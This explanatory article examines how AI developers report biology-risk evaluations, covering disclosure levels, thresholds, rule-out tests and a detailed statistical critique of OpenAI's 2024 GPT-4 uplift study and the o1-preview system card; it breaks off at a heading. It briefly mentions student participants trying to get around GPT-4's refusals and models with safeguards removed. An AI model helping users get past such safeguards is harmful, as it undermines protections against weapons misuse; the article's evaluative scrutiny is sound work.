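# Outside scrutiny of AI developers' published biology risk findings

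## What developers publish about biology risk, and what they leave out

Companies that build large AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, including the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The knowledge of virology and laboratory technique that makes a model useful to a researcher could also make it useful to a terrorist. OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) report their results in a system card, a public document released with the model. The card gives scores and a conclusion but usually leaves out the test questions, the grading rubrics and much of the data.

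Since 2024, statisticians, biosecurity researchers and independent reviewers have checked the summaries developers publish for mistakes. Some concluded that a company had understated the danger shown by its own results, and others that there was little evidence for the alarm. Their arguments depend on how the tests work, who sees the full results, and the level of AI ability at which a company has promised to act. They also assume that readers know some basic statistics.

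### The evidence in a system card

The easiest evidence to produce is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a widely used benchmark, the VCT, which has 322 questions by PhD-level virologists on the know-how needed for virology lab work. Anyone with access to the questions can rerun the test on each new model and compare its score with the expert baseline, the score human specialists get. According to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Claude went from below the expert baseline on the VCT to comfortably above it within a year, even though the experts answered questions in their own specialities. This is good evidence that the model has the knowledge, but weak evidence about whether a novice could extract and use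 it, because real misuse would involve weeks of back-and-forth, which a benchmark doesn't test.

In expert red-teaming, specialists act as the adversary, question the model at length, and judge how useful its help would be. Unlike a scoring rule, they can follow up on a partly good answer and notice when a plausible plan would fail. But the result is an opinion, and Zhang points out that it depends heavily on who the experts are and what resources they get.

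An uplift study measures how much difference a model makes, which is what a developer most wants to know. Some participants get the model, while a control group gets only other resources, usually the internet. In Anthropic's planning trials, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a hypothetical bioweapon, some of them using a version of Claude with its safeguards removed, and biodefence experts graded the plans. Because these trials test only written plans, they provide little evidence about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn in the lab and seldom write down. A trial in a real laboratory tests this knowledge more directly, though the participants, the time limit and the choice of tasks can still affect the result.

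### Who sees what

The public summary is the least detailed of several levels of disclosure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on 8 July, describes the others. Besides system cards, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The public gets a redacted version, in which Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists and tries to give a brief reason. Regular staff get a version with minimal redactions, and at least 200 employees get the full text. Selected outside reviewers may receive a private version with almost nothing removed. They publish comments, including on whether the redactions were reasonable.

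That outside review is compulsory only when a report is so heavily redacted that a public reader could not meaningfully assess its conclusions, and the report also covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. A model that is dangerous only in biology does not require the review, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the company's governing bodies, can still ask for one.

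OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is looser. It commits OpenAI to publishing the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations and its reasons for release, but allows the company to redact or summarise them. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google sets out a loosely worded aim to share evaluation designs and results with government authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety.

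Companies have real reasons to withhold information. Some details are hazardous. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), gives as examples detailed information on acquiring weapons and little-known facts about particular pathogens. Publishing a test's questions and answers can also spoil the test, because they may end up in the next model's training data and that model would then score well from memory. Companies also have commercial interests to protect, which Anthropic lists among its grounds for redaction, along with public safety, legal obligations and privacy.

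Safety is not a good explanation when a card omits the number of questions in a test, the number of people in each arm of a trial, the margin of error, or the range of scores that would have reassured the company, because an attacker learns nothing from these details. McCaslin and colleagues consulted biosecurity experts and people who know the developers' testing, changed or dropped whatever those advisers flagged as sensitive, and still asked for all of these details. A developer can even publish a test question with the pathogen and the procedure blacked out and still show how hard it is.

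### What the law requires

Until recently all this was voluntary. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) changed that in the state, and took effect on 1 January 2026 according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). According to the law firm ZwillGen's summary, every developer of a frontier model must publish a short transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state whether outside evaluators took part. A system card can meet all these requirements. Developers may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

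Large developers must also publish a safety framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but they note that nobody yet knows what would count as a violation. Reports of serious safety incidents go to the state, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that California's public records law does not cover them.

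AI developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's Code of Practice to show that they comply with its AI Act. The rules behind the code have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The code's safety chapter concerns only what the Commission calls the small number of providers of the most advanced models. Signatories send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) also calls for them to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

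A summary of results is thus a legal duty in California. Neither regime, on these accounts, makes a company print the sample size.

### The thresholds

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards. Much of the disagreement over biology results is about whether a model has reached one.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four risk levels. A model was "medium" if it gave existing experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat. It was "high" if it did the same for anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, or if it enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat. OpenAI could release only models that scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place. The April 2025 revision dropped "low" and "medium", kept "High" for help to novices, and covered novel threats only under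 "Critical".

Anthropic's ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is now a package of safeguards, not a level of ability. It includes automatic filters on dangerous exchanges and protection against theft of the model. Under an earlier edition of the policy, Anthropic could release a model with the lighter ASL-2 package only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The 2026 policy describes two chemical and biological thresholds in words, and the company's system cards call them CB-1 and CB-2. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on one of those cards, matches CB-1 to known weapons, while CB-2 concerns novel ones.

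| Threshold | Who gets the help | To do what | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI "High" (2025) | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI "Critical" (2025) | An expert; or no one, if the model completes the whole cycle itself | Develop a highly dangerous novel threat; or make a regulated or novel one | Not stated |
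| Anthropic CB-1 | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Not stated |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Develop and deploy a novel weapon with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse, without a world-leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 |
| Google "CBRN uplift level 1" | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm at severe scale | No generative AI |

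The last column matters because search engines now have AI answers built in. An uplift study whose control group uses today's internet therefore measures a smaller gap than the one these definitions describe.

The wording of risk thresholds can also be vague, and it changes. A critic complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that "High" could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold in May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old text referred to helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new text requires that the model functionally replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new test looks harder to meet, since a model might speed up such a team a great deal without replacing anyone. Google has added a lower "tracked" level for attacks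 that would do significant but not severe harm.

### Ruling a danger out

Nobody can test the risk directly by having novices build a weapon, so developers use a rule-out test, which is easier than the dangerous task. They reason that a model capable of the dangerous task would pass the easier test, so a model that clearly fails the test cannot do the dangerous task.

McCaslin and colleagues describe a hypothetical multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates score 60%. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert troubleshooting skill, but a higher score is only slight evidence that a model has the skill, so the model needs further testing.

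The argument fails if the test is not easier, or if it covers techniques that an attacker would not need. It also fails if the model did worse than it could have. Elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, attempts and computing budget that testers use to bring out a model's best performance, is never perfect, and a model that refuses half the questions on safety grounds will appear to know less than it does. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on ability. A developer also has to set the cut-off before seeing the score, or it can choose one to suit the result.

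When a model passes a rule-out test, there is one less reason to think it safe, but the result does not show that it is dangerous. When Anthropic put ASL-3 safeguards on Claude Opus 4, it said it could no longer confidently rule out meaningful help to people with basic science backgrounds, which is a much weaker claim than saying the model gives such help. OpenAI reasoned the same way about cyberattacks in August 2026, when it announced it could not rule out critical abilities in that area.

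David Krueger, a professor of machine learning whom Zhang quotes, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That seems too strong for weak models, because a very low score on an easy, well-run test is decent evidence that a model lacks the ability. But leading models no longer score that low on the easy tests, and the harder tests that remain rule out much less.

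### Reading a small trial

Suppose a company recruits 40 novices and randomly assigns 20 to use a model and 20 to use only the internet. All attempt the same harmless laboratory-planning task. Nine of the model users succeed (45%), compared with four of the internet-only users (20%), a difference of 25 percentage points. These numbers are invented, but trials of roughly this size are fairly common.

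The null hypothesis is that the model made no difference. If so, the same 13 people would have succeeded in either group, and the nine-to-four split came from the random assignment. If the 40 participants were repeatedly divided at random into two groups of 20, the 13 successes would split at least this unevenly, in either direction, about 18% of the time, which gives a p-value of 0.18. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so this one is not significant.

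The data are compatible with no effect, and also with a model that more than doubles a novice's chances, so they do not show that the model gave no uplift. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval runs from 3 points worse with the model to 53 points better. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. The p-value of 0.18 is the probability of a difference at least this large if the model had no effect. It does not mean there is an 82% chance that the model helps.

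Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If the true success rates are 45% and 20%, a trial with 20 people in each group would reach significance only about three times in ten, even though the effect is large. The company would need about 60 people in each group to reach 80% power, a common target. If the observed success rates stayed the same in groups of that size (27 successes against 12), the gap would still be 25 points, but the p-value would drop below 0.01 and the interval would narrow to between 9 and 41 points.

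When a safety test misses a real effect, the result looks reassuring, and a company that runs a small trial is more likely to get such a result. The dispute over OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4 was about this problem. Statistical significance also doesn't measure importance. With enough participants, even a trivial gap becomes significant, and biologists have to judge whether a 25-point gap on a planning task matters for security.

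Anthropic's first laboratory trial, in 2024, had only eight participants and found no evidence of uplift. If the company divided them evenly and scored each person only as passing or failing, the result could have been statistically significant only if all four people in one group succeeded and all four in the other failed. Everyone, including those with only the internet, did surprisingly well on the fairly basic protocols, which left the model little room to help. Anthropic wrote that the pilot gave no strong evidence either way.

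## OpenAI's GPT-4 study of 2024 and the dispute over statistical significance

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, published on 31 January 2024, tested whether AI helps people find out how to make a biological weapon. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.) The trial had 100 participants, which made it the largest of its kind to OpenAI's knowledge. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in the accuracy of people's answers, too small to be conclusive. Critics soon replied that the effect was significant in OpenAI's own data and that a statistical correction had hidden it, though OpenAI had said much the same in a footnote.

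### How the trial worked

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly split each cohort into a group of 25 with only the internet and a group of 25 with the internet and GPT-4.

OpenAI divides the making of a biological weapon into five stages: ideation (choosing an agent), acquisition, magnification (producing enough of it), formulation (making it stable enough to use) and release. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote one research task for each stage. Every participant attempted all five tasks, in random order, in a supervised session of up to five hours. The tasks dealt with different agents and processes so that no participant would learn how to make any one weapon. OpenAI published only one task, as an example, and a few of the scoring criteria.

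Graders scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy (whether it included all the key steps), completeness (whether it included the practical details needed to carry them out) and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and asked participants how hard they had found it. A Gryphon expert with a PhD in virology graded the answers using a detailed rubric, a second expert confirmed the scores, and OpenAI then checked them with a model. The human graders did not know which participants had used GPT-4.

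The experts and students used different versions of GPT-4. Experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions without refusing, which OpenAI considered too sensitive to give to students. Students had the ordinary version, and some spent much of their time trying to get around its safeguards. Using a simple text search, OpenAI found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. If experts gained more from the model, the trial cannot show whether this was because they knew more biology or because they used the research version.

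OpenAI's rules at the time barred the release of a model that gave this kind of help to people with basic training, but not one that gave it only to experts. The students' result was therefore the one relevant to the release limit. The limit applied to models with their safeguards in place, so the ordinary GPT-4 was a reasonable choice. But the result is a poor guide to what a student could do with a stolen copy of the model, or after finding a reliable way past its refusals.

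### The results and the footnote

Averaged over the five tasks, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it, and the difference for students was 0.25 points. For completeness, the differences were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI warned that the completeness scores might partly reflect length, because models write long answers and people using a search engine don't always write down everything they find. Innovation scores were low in every group. People with GPT-4 were no faster than people without it and found the tasks about as hard.

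On magnification and formulation, GPT-4 brought the students up to the level of experts who had only the internet. But the students' mean gain was only 0.25 points per task, or 1.25 points over all five tasks. Unless the model lowered their scores on other tasks, the experts can't have been far ahead of students who lacked GPT-4 on those two tasks. A test on which PhD biologists barely beat students may fail to measure much of what makes an expert dangerous.

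OpenAI also counted how many people in each group scored at least 8 for accuracy, which it used as a threshold for increased concern. On almost every task, more people reached 8 with GPT-4 than without it.

OpenAI reported that none of these differences was statistically significant. But it added in a footnote to the accuracy result that if it had assessed only total accuracy, and so had not adjusted for multiple comparisons, "this difference would be statistically significant".

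OpenAI doesn't specify which difference its footnote refers to. The footnote is attached to a sentence about both cohorts, and a news report quoted in *OpenAI says there's only a small chance ChatGPT will help create bioweapons* took it to cover all the participants together. The company used t-tests, which compare the gap between two averages with the gap that chance alone would tend to produce. The tests were one-sided, meaning that only a gain from GPT-4 could count as significant. With 25 people in each group, a gain passes such a test at the 0.05 level if it is larger than about 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average). For the students' gain of 0.25 points to pass, the standard deviation would have to be at most about half a point, which is implausibly small on a ten-point scale. The experts' gain of 0.88 points would pass with any standard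 deviation up to about 1.9, which is an ordinary spread. The result for all 100 people pooled together would also pass. OpenAI therefore almost certainly meant either the experts or everyone, not the students alone.

If it meant the experts, "mild" is debatable. A gain of 0.47 standard deviations, the smallest consistent with the footnote, would put the average GPT-4 user ahead of about 68% of the control group.

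Many readers took away only the main verdict. *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, a newsletter item about the study, reported "not significant" as "negligible additional risk" and welcomed the result as a counter to alarm. OpenAI was more cautious. It wrote that GPT-4 without refusals may increase experts' ability to get information about biological threats, and said it did not know how much the increase mattered.

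### The Bonferroni correction

A researcher who runs one test at the 0.05 level accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no real effect. The chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of tests. With ten independent tests and no real effects, it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With fifty, it is about 92%, and on average two or three tests will look significant by luck. Someone who reports only those tests can appear to have found an effect that doesn't exist.

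The Bonferroni correction is the simplest remedy. A researcher who runs *m* tests counts a result as significant only if its p-value is below 0.05/*m*. The chance of at least one false alarm is never more than the sum of the separate chances, so it is at most 5% for the whole set. For ten tests, each p-value must be below 0.005, and for fifty, below 0.001.

OpenAI does not state how many tests it corrected for, so outsiders can't tell how strict its significance threshold was. It compared the groups "across all metrics, for each task, and for each cohort", which implies 50 tests (five metrics × five tasks × two cohorts). If it treated accuracy as a separate family, there were ten tests in that family.

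The significance threshold was probably too strict, because the tests were not independent. *Post-Model-Selection Statistical Inference with Interrupted Time Series Designs* (2021), a statistics paper on a Californian gun law, explains that the Bonferroni correction overcorrects when tests depend on one another, which makes real effects needlessly hard to detect. If all fifty results always rose and fell together, they would amount to a single test, and Bonferroni would require a threshold of 0.001 when 0.05 would be enough. OpenAI's results were not that closely related, but the same people did all five tasks, and someone who lists all the key steps of a process will usually supply more of the details too.

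Some corrections are less strict than Bonferroni, but a popular one, the Holm procedure, would not have changed OpenAI's conclusion. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/*m*, where *m* is the number of tests, then the next smallest with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure. The first step is the same as Bonferroni's, so since none of OpenAI's results passed Bonferroni, none would have passed Holm. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which allows more false positives, might have given a different answer. With fifty tests, it would count ten p-values of 0.01 or less as significant, even if none was below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.001.

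### How much the correction could hide

With 25 people in each group, the trial had low statistical power even before the correction. The smallest effect it could detect with 80% power is roughly (*a* + 0.84) × √(2/25) standard deviations, where *a* depends on how strict the test is. For a single one-sided test at 0.05, *a* is 1.64 and the smallest detectable effect is 0.70 standard deviations. For a threshold of 0.001, *a* rises to 3.09 and the smallest detectable effect to 1.11.

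| Tests corrected for | p-value needed | Smallest effect detectable with 80% power | Chance of missing an effect of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.70 standard deviations | 20% |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.97 | 54% |
| 50 | 0.001 | 1.11 | 73% |

An effect of 1.11 standard deviations is very large and would put the average GPT-4 user ahead of about 87% of the people who had only the internet. If OpenAI did correct for fifty tests, an improvement of that size in one task would still have failed to reach statistical significance one time in five. An effect of 0.70, which is large by the standards of most research on people, would have failed to reach it nearly three times in four. OpenAI would have needed about 63 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.70 with 80% power after the same correction.

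Assuming the experts' scores had a standard deviation of 1.9, the smallest gain the trial could reliably detect rises from about 1.3 points to about 2.1. Scores on a single task usually vary more than a person's average over five, so the true thresholds for individual tasks were probably higher still. The trial was therefore unlikely to confirm a gain of 0.88 points.

OpenAI acknowledged that its sample allowed it to detect "only very large effect sizes". It kept the sample small partly because of cost and partly because everyone who takes part learns something about making biological weapons. OpenAI wanted a test that it and other developers could repeat without training more and more people in the subject. This is a real difficulty, and it's peculiar to the field, because a trial of a blood-pressure drug doesn't become more dangerous as it enrols more patients. The evidence is still weak,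 however. McCaslin and colleagues accept that developers may have to run small trials, and ask them not to overstate their results.

### Gary Marcus's objections

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, published a long critique soon after the study came out. He argued that OpenAI had applied a needless correction that made a significant result look weak. He considered this the reverse of p-hacking, in which researchers try many tests until a weak result looks significant, and thought OpenAI had probably done it by accident.

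Marcus mainly argues that the Bonferroni correction suits studies in which a researcher tries many unrelated comparisons with no particular hypothesis. OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis, that GPT-4 makes people's answers more accurate. The natural test is to add up each person's accuracy scores and compare the totals once. A single test needs no correction, and OpenAI confirms in a footnote that the result would have been significant.

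This is a good argument, and OpenAI's write-up supports it. OpenAI lists accuracy first among its measures, uses it in its headline finding, and set its threshold for concern as an accuracy score. If asked in advance to pick the most important measure, the company would likely have chosen total accuracy.

OpenAI does not name a main outcome chosen in advance, and choosing one after seeing the data is weaker than planning it. Five measures and two cohorts gave ten possible totals, even without pooling the cohorts. Someone free to pick the best of ten would find a significant total up to 40% of the time even if GPT-4 were useless. Accuracy was not an arbitrary choice, so the true risk of a false alarm here is well below 40%. It is still more than the 5% that an unadjusted test implies, and because OpenAI's text gives no p-value for the 0.88-point gain, readers can't tell whether the gain passed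 that test easily or narrowly. Marcus in effect concedes the point by asking for a larger study of experts with a single preregistered test, meaning one put on record before any data are collected.

OpenAI's appendix also totals accuracy in a way that gives Marcus less support. For each person, the company counted the tasks with an accuracy score at or above a cut-off. With the cut-off at 7 or 8, the experts' gains were "moderately large" but not statistically significant. Marcus rightly says that cut-offs throw away information, since an answer that improves from 4 to 7 doesn't change the count when the cut-off is 8. Still, whether the gain in total accuracy is significant depends on how the total is calculated, which is a reason to treat the evidence as suggestive.

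Marcus also pointed out that more experts scored at least 8 in the GPT-4 group than in the control group on all five tasks. He compared this to five coins all landing tails, which has a 1 in 32 chance, and wrote that the result is significant even by this crude measure.

The coin-flip figure of 1 in 32 is right only if how well someone does on one task is unrelated to how well they do on the others. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks. If chance had put a few of the ablest biologists in the GPT-4 group, that group would tend to be ahead on every task even if GPT-4 was useless. The size of this effect depends on the correlation between one person's scores on different tasks, where 0 means the scores are unrelated and 1 means they move together exactly. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of tasks, a useless model would come out ahead on all five about one time in six. With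 a correlation of 1, it would do so half the time.

The same problem affects a prediction Marcus quotes from an academic friend. The friend expected an analysis of covariance, a method that compares groups while adjusting for other differences between people, to show a "massively significant" effect, because nine of the ten comparisons (five tasks in two cohorts) went the same way. These comparisons come from only two sets of people, so they are not independent. If they were independent and each was equally likely to go either way, at least nine would go in the predicted direction only about 1% of the time. The footnote shows only that total accuracy was significant, and nothing in the study supports "massively".

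Marcus also noticed that four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8 on the formulation task, compared with one of the 25 without it. Marcus wrote that, on one reading, experts were four times more likely to succeed with the model, and called it shocking that neither OpenAI nor the media had mentioned this.

Five people reached a score of 8. If GPT-4 made no difference, random assignment would still have put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time (the one-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts). By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with anything from GPT-4 halving an expert's chances of reaching that score to multiplying them by more than thirty. OpenAI ran a similar test, Barnard's, and also found no statistically significant difference. The comparison was also one of ten in the table, and the Bonferroni correction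 is meant to discourage singling out a striking result afterwards. A score of 8 is also not the same as success, since OpenAI says that in principle only a 10 indicates that someone could carry out the step.

Marcus makes a smaller error in describing the 0.88 points as an average over five different measures. The figure is the gain in accuracy alone, averaged over five tasks. Including the other measures would probably have weakened the result, because three of them showed no clear effect.

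Finally, Marcus complained that OpenAI had reported neither its p-value nor the test it used, and said that a competent journal would not allow this. The complaint about the p-value is fair, but the one about the test is less clearly so. In June 2026, an appendix on the web page said that OpenAI had run one-sided t-tests and had got the same result with the Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks instead of averages. Marcus may have overlooked this passage, or OpenAI may have added it after his criticism. No copy of the page from early 2024 has turned up to show which happened.

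Most importantly, Marcus was right that a non-significant result from 25 people per group gives no assurance of safety. The weakest part of OpenAI's conclusion is the phrase "at most", because if the experts' total only just passed the uncorrected test, the data would be compatible with a true gain of up to about 1.9 points, more than twice what OpenAI observed.

### False alarms and missed dangers

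OpenAI itself raised the best argument against its method. It wrote that much of modern statistics aims to prevent false positives, in which a researcher reports an effect that doesn't exist. That makes sense in a science where such errors are often published. But OpenAI wanted a "tripwire", a test that would warn of danger, and for a tripwire a false negative could be far more harmful. A false alarm leads to more testing or unnecessary safeguards, while a missed effect could lead a company to release a model that helps someone make a weapon.

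This makes the choice of Bonferroni odd. If OpenAI corrected for fifty tests, it cut the chance of a false alarm in each test from 5% to 0.1%, but raised the chance of missing an effect of 0.70 standard deviations from 20% to 73%. A company that feared missed dangers more than false alarms would have accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer dangers. OpenAI did at least disclose the correction publicly, and it reported the uncorrected result, though only in a footnote.

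Two years later, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) turned this argument into advice in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. They warn that the Bonferroni correction can hide real risks, and ask researchers to report p-values with and without a correction. They also recommend 95% statistical power instead of 80%. For a single test of an effect of half a standard deviation, this raises the number of people needed in each group from about 50 to about 87.

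They also recommend equivalence testing, which would have exposed the problem with "at most". Researchers set the largest gain that would not matter for security, and they can call the model safe only if the whole range of plausible gains falls below that limit. A small, noisy study produces a wide range, so it fails the test. If OpenAI had set the limit at 1 point, its observed gain of 0.88 would have left room for an error of only 0.12 points, which is far more precise than a study of 50 experts could be.

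OpenAI said it did not know what increase in access to information would be dangerous. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest planning studies around the smallest effect that matters for safety, and give the example of a model that multiplies human performance by five. That threshold can't work on OpenAI's 10-point scale, because no model could reach it and so every model would pass. Vaccaro's team put GPT-4's effect at 1.15 times the internet-only score, without stating which cohort or measure they used. If they used the experts' accuracy, the internet-only average was about 6 out of 10, and even a perfect score would be only 1.7 times as high.

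Amazon has tried a different rule in a trial covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). The researchers kept the Bonferroni correction but fixed their criteria before the trial. A gain counts as material only if it is statistically significant and equals at least 10% of the scale's range. It must meet both criteria when people write a plan from scratch with the model's help and also when they use the model to improve an existing plan.

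On a scale from 1 to 10, a tenth of the range is 0.9 points, so the GPT-4 experts' average gain of 0.88 falls just short. The comparison is not quite fair, because Gupta and colleagues judge each stage of a plan separately, and a gain on any one stage can trigger their rule. An average of 0.88 over five tasks makes it likely that GPT-4 added more than 0.9 on at least one of them. It would then have been large enough for Amazon's rule but not significant enough, and the correction would again have decided the matter. Settling the criteria beforehand stops a company from adjusting them to suit the result. It does nothing for a sample that is too small. (Gupta and colleagues are also an unreliable guide to the earlier study, which they wrongly describe as lacking a control group and random assignment.)

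### Access to information

Marcus thought OpenAI had understated the danger, but Matthew Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that March, thought the company's conclusion might be too strong. OpenAI had reported a mild uplift in the accuracy of "biological threat creation", but participants had only looked up information and written it down. A person with a better written answer still needs materials, a laboratory and the skill to use it, so a gain in written accuracy could overstate the danger in practice.

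OpenAI agreed with most of this. It listed the lack of physical work among the study's limitations, and its staff had been surprised by how much dangerous material was already online. Because bioterrorism is rare despite this, OpenAI reasoned that the bottleneck is more likely to be laboratory access or expertise than information. The easy access to information also helps explain the small gains, because it left GPT-4 less to add.

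But measuring only information can overstate or understate the risk. A model might be little better than a search engine at supplying a protocol but much better at working out why the protocol failed, and a written test with a five-hour limit would miss that second kind of help. Walsh made the same complaint about a trial in which the think tank RAND found no significant benefit from chatbots in planning an attack. The objection applies to any conclusion about weapons drawn from a test of research skills, whether worrying or reassuring.

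Other features of the trial probably reduced the gains. GPT-4 could not browse the web or run its data-analysis tools. Using it was optional, and a few people in the GPT-4 groups never used it. All participants worked alone. The time limit seems to have mattered less, since only two of the 100 participants failed to finish and the median time was about three hours, although real attackers could spend months.

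Walsh also pointed out that if a participant missed an early step, the later steps in that part of the answer earned nothing, even if they were correct. OpenAI had a sensible reason for this rule, because a process that fails at the start never reaches the end. But someone who made one early mistake and got everything else right could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. When single errors change scores this much, a real difference between groups is harder to detect with 25 people in a group.

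Walsh seems to have been mistaken about the number of threat scenarios in the trial. The article describes the trial as using just one, which might not represent others, but OpenAI says that each task involved a different agent and process. Generalising from the results is still a concern, though a lesser one, because each stage had only one task.

Walsh noted that more participants could have made the same differences significant. At $100 an hour, the rate Walsh gave for the experts, another 50 experts working the full five hours would have cost $25,000 in pay. Vetting, secure rooms and grading would have added to that, but OpenAI could easily have afforded the pay. Walsh also pointed out that people will suspect a conflict of interest if a company tests its own product, but a university or nonprofit can't easily get an unreleased model or a version that doesn't refuse requests.

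### The raw data

OpenAI did release data from the trial, which is rare. The company refers readers to raw data in the appendix, which has a section for downloads. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine results from trials of harmful uses by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and RAND, and OpenAI's is the only one whose data they mark as available.

Nobody seems to have published a reanalysis. Marcus based his argument on OpenAI's charts, table and footnote. The 1.15 ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues give is the closest to a recalculation, but it does not settle the dispute. Anyone with the individual scores could determine whether the footnote refers to the experts or to everyone, what the p-value was, and how closely one person's results on different tasks were related. They could also run the analysis of covariance that Marcus's friend predicted would be decisive.

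Later in 2024 OpenAI ran another trial on the same five stages, again with questions from Gryphon. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), it randomly assigned both experts and novices to the internet, the ordinary GPT-4o, or a research version that did not refuse. This corrected one flaw in the earlier design by letting the company separate the effect of expertise from the effect of refusals. OpenAI reported the results as a chart of pass rates.

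## The o1-preview system card and the missing comparison with experts

In September 2024, eight months after its GPT-4 study, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers. In the system card, OpenAI (2024) rated the model "medium" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. It had rated GPT-4o "low" a month earlier. OpenAI concluded that o1-preview could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat but could not enable non-experts to create one, because that takes "hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace".

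In late 2024, Luca Righetti, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later a co-author of the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, published a critique of the claim about non-experts. Righetti argued that OpenAI's published results did not support the claim, partly because the company left out of the card how well human experts do on the same tests. Righetti did not argue that o1-preview was dangerous.

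### What a "high" rating would have required

If OpenAI had rated o1-preview "high", meaning it could meaningfully help people with basic training, it could not have released the model until safeguards reduced the risk to "medium". Righetti's examples of such safeguards are removing weapons-related material from the training data and training the model to refuse dangerous questions more reliably. A "medium" rating didn't require these steps, but in its December 2024 card for the full o1 model, OpenAI described filtering its training data and writing new refusal policies, and gave the recent rise to "medium" as a reason for strengthening its safeguards.

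The evidence that o1-preview helped experts was fairly good. Six biologists used it for a week, and all found it significantly more useful than the internet alone. OpenAI also had 44 biology experts compare pairs of answers, one from a model and one from a human expert. The judges preferred the answers of o1-preview's research version, which lacked the extra safety training, in 72% of comparisons for accuracy and 74% for ease of carrying out in a laboratory. The human answers were drawn from the three best that experts had given in an earlier trial. The result on ease casts some doubt on the claim about non-experts, since a beginner needs instructions that are easy to follow. But the judges only read the answers, and nobody tried to follow them.

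OpenAI was preparing a test in a real laboratory with Los Alamos National Laboratory, but released the model before completing the test and reported no preliminary results. That left three multiple-choice tests. Two came from LAB-Bench, a benchmark by the research organisation FutureHouse that Righetti's employer had helped to fund. The third was a private test that OpenAI had built with Gryphon Scientific, its partner in the GPT-4 study.

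Righetti treated all three as rule-out tests and asked whether each was clearly easier than helping a novice, and whether o1-preview clearly failed it.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview, research version | o1-preview, with safety training | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 57.4% | 74.5% | 73.1%; final model 81% | About 79% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 66.7% | 69.1% | 66.7% | Median 57%, consensus 80% |
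| Cloning Scenarios | 39.4% | 39.4% | 36.4% | 60% |

The September card had none of the figures in the last column. Except for the 81%, the model scores come from OpenAI's charts and use a method called consensus@32, in which the model answers each question 32 times and only its most frequent answer counts.

### ProtocolQA

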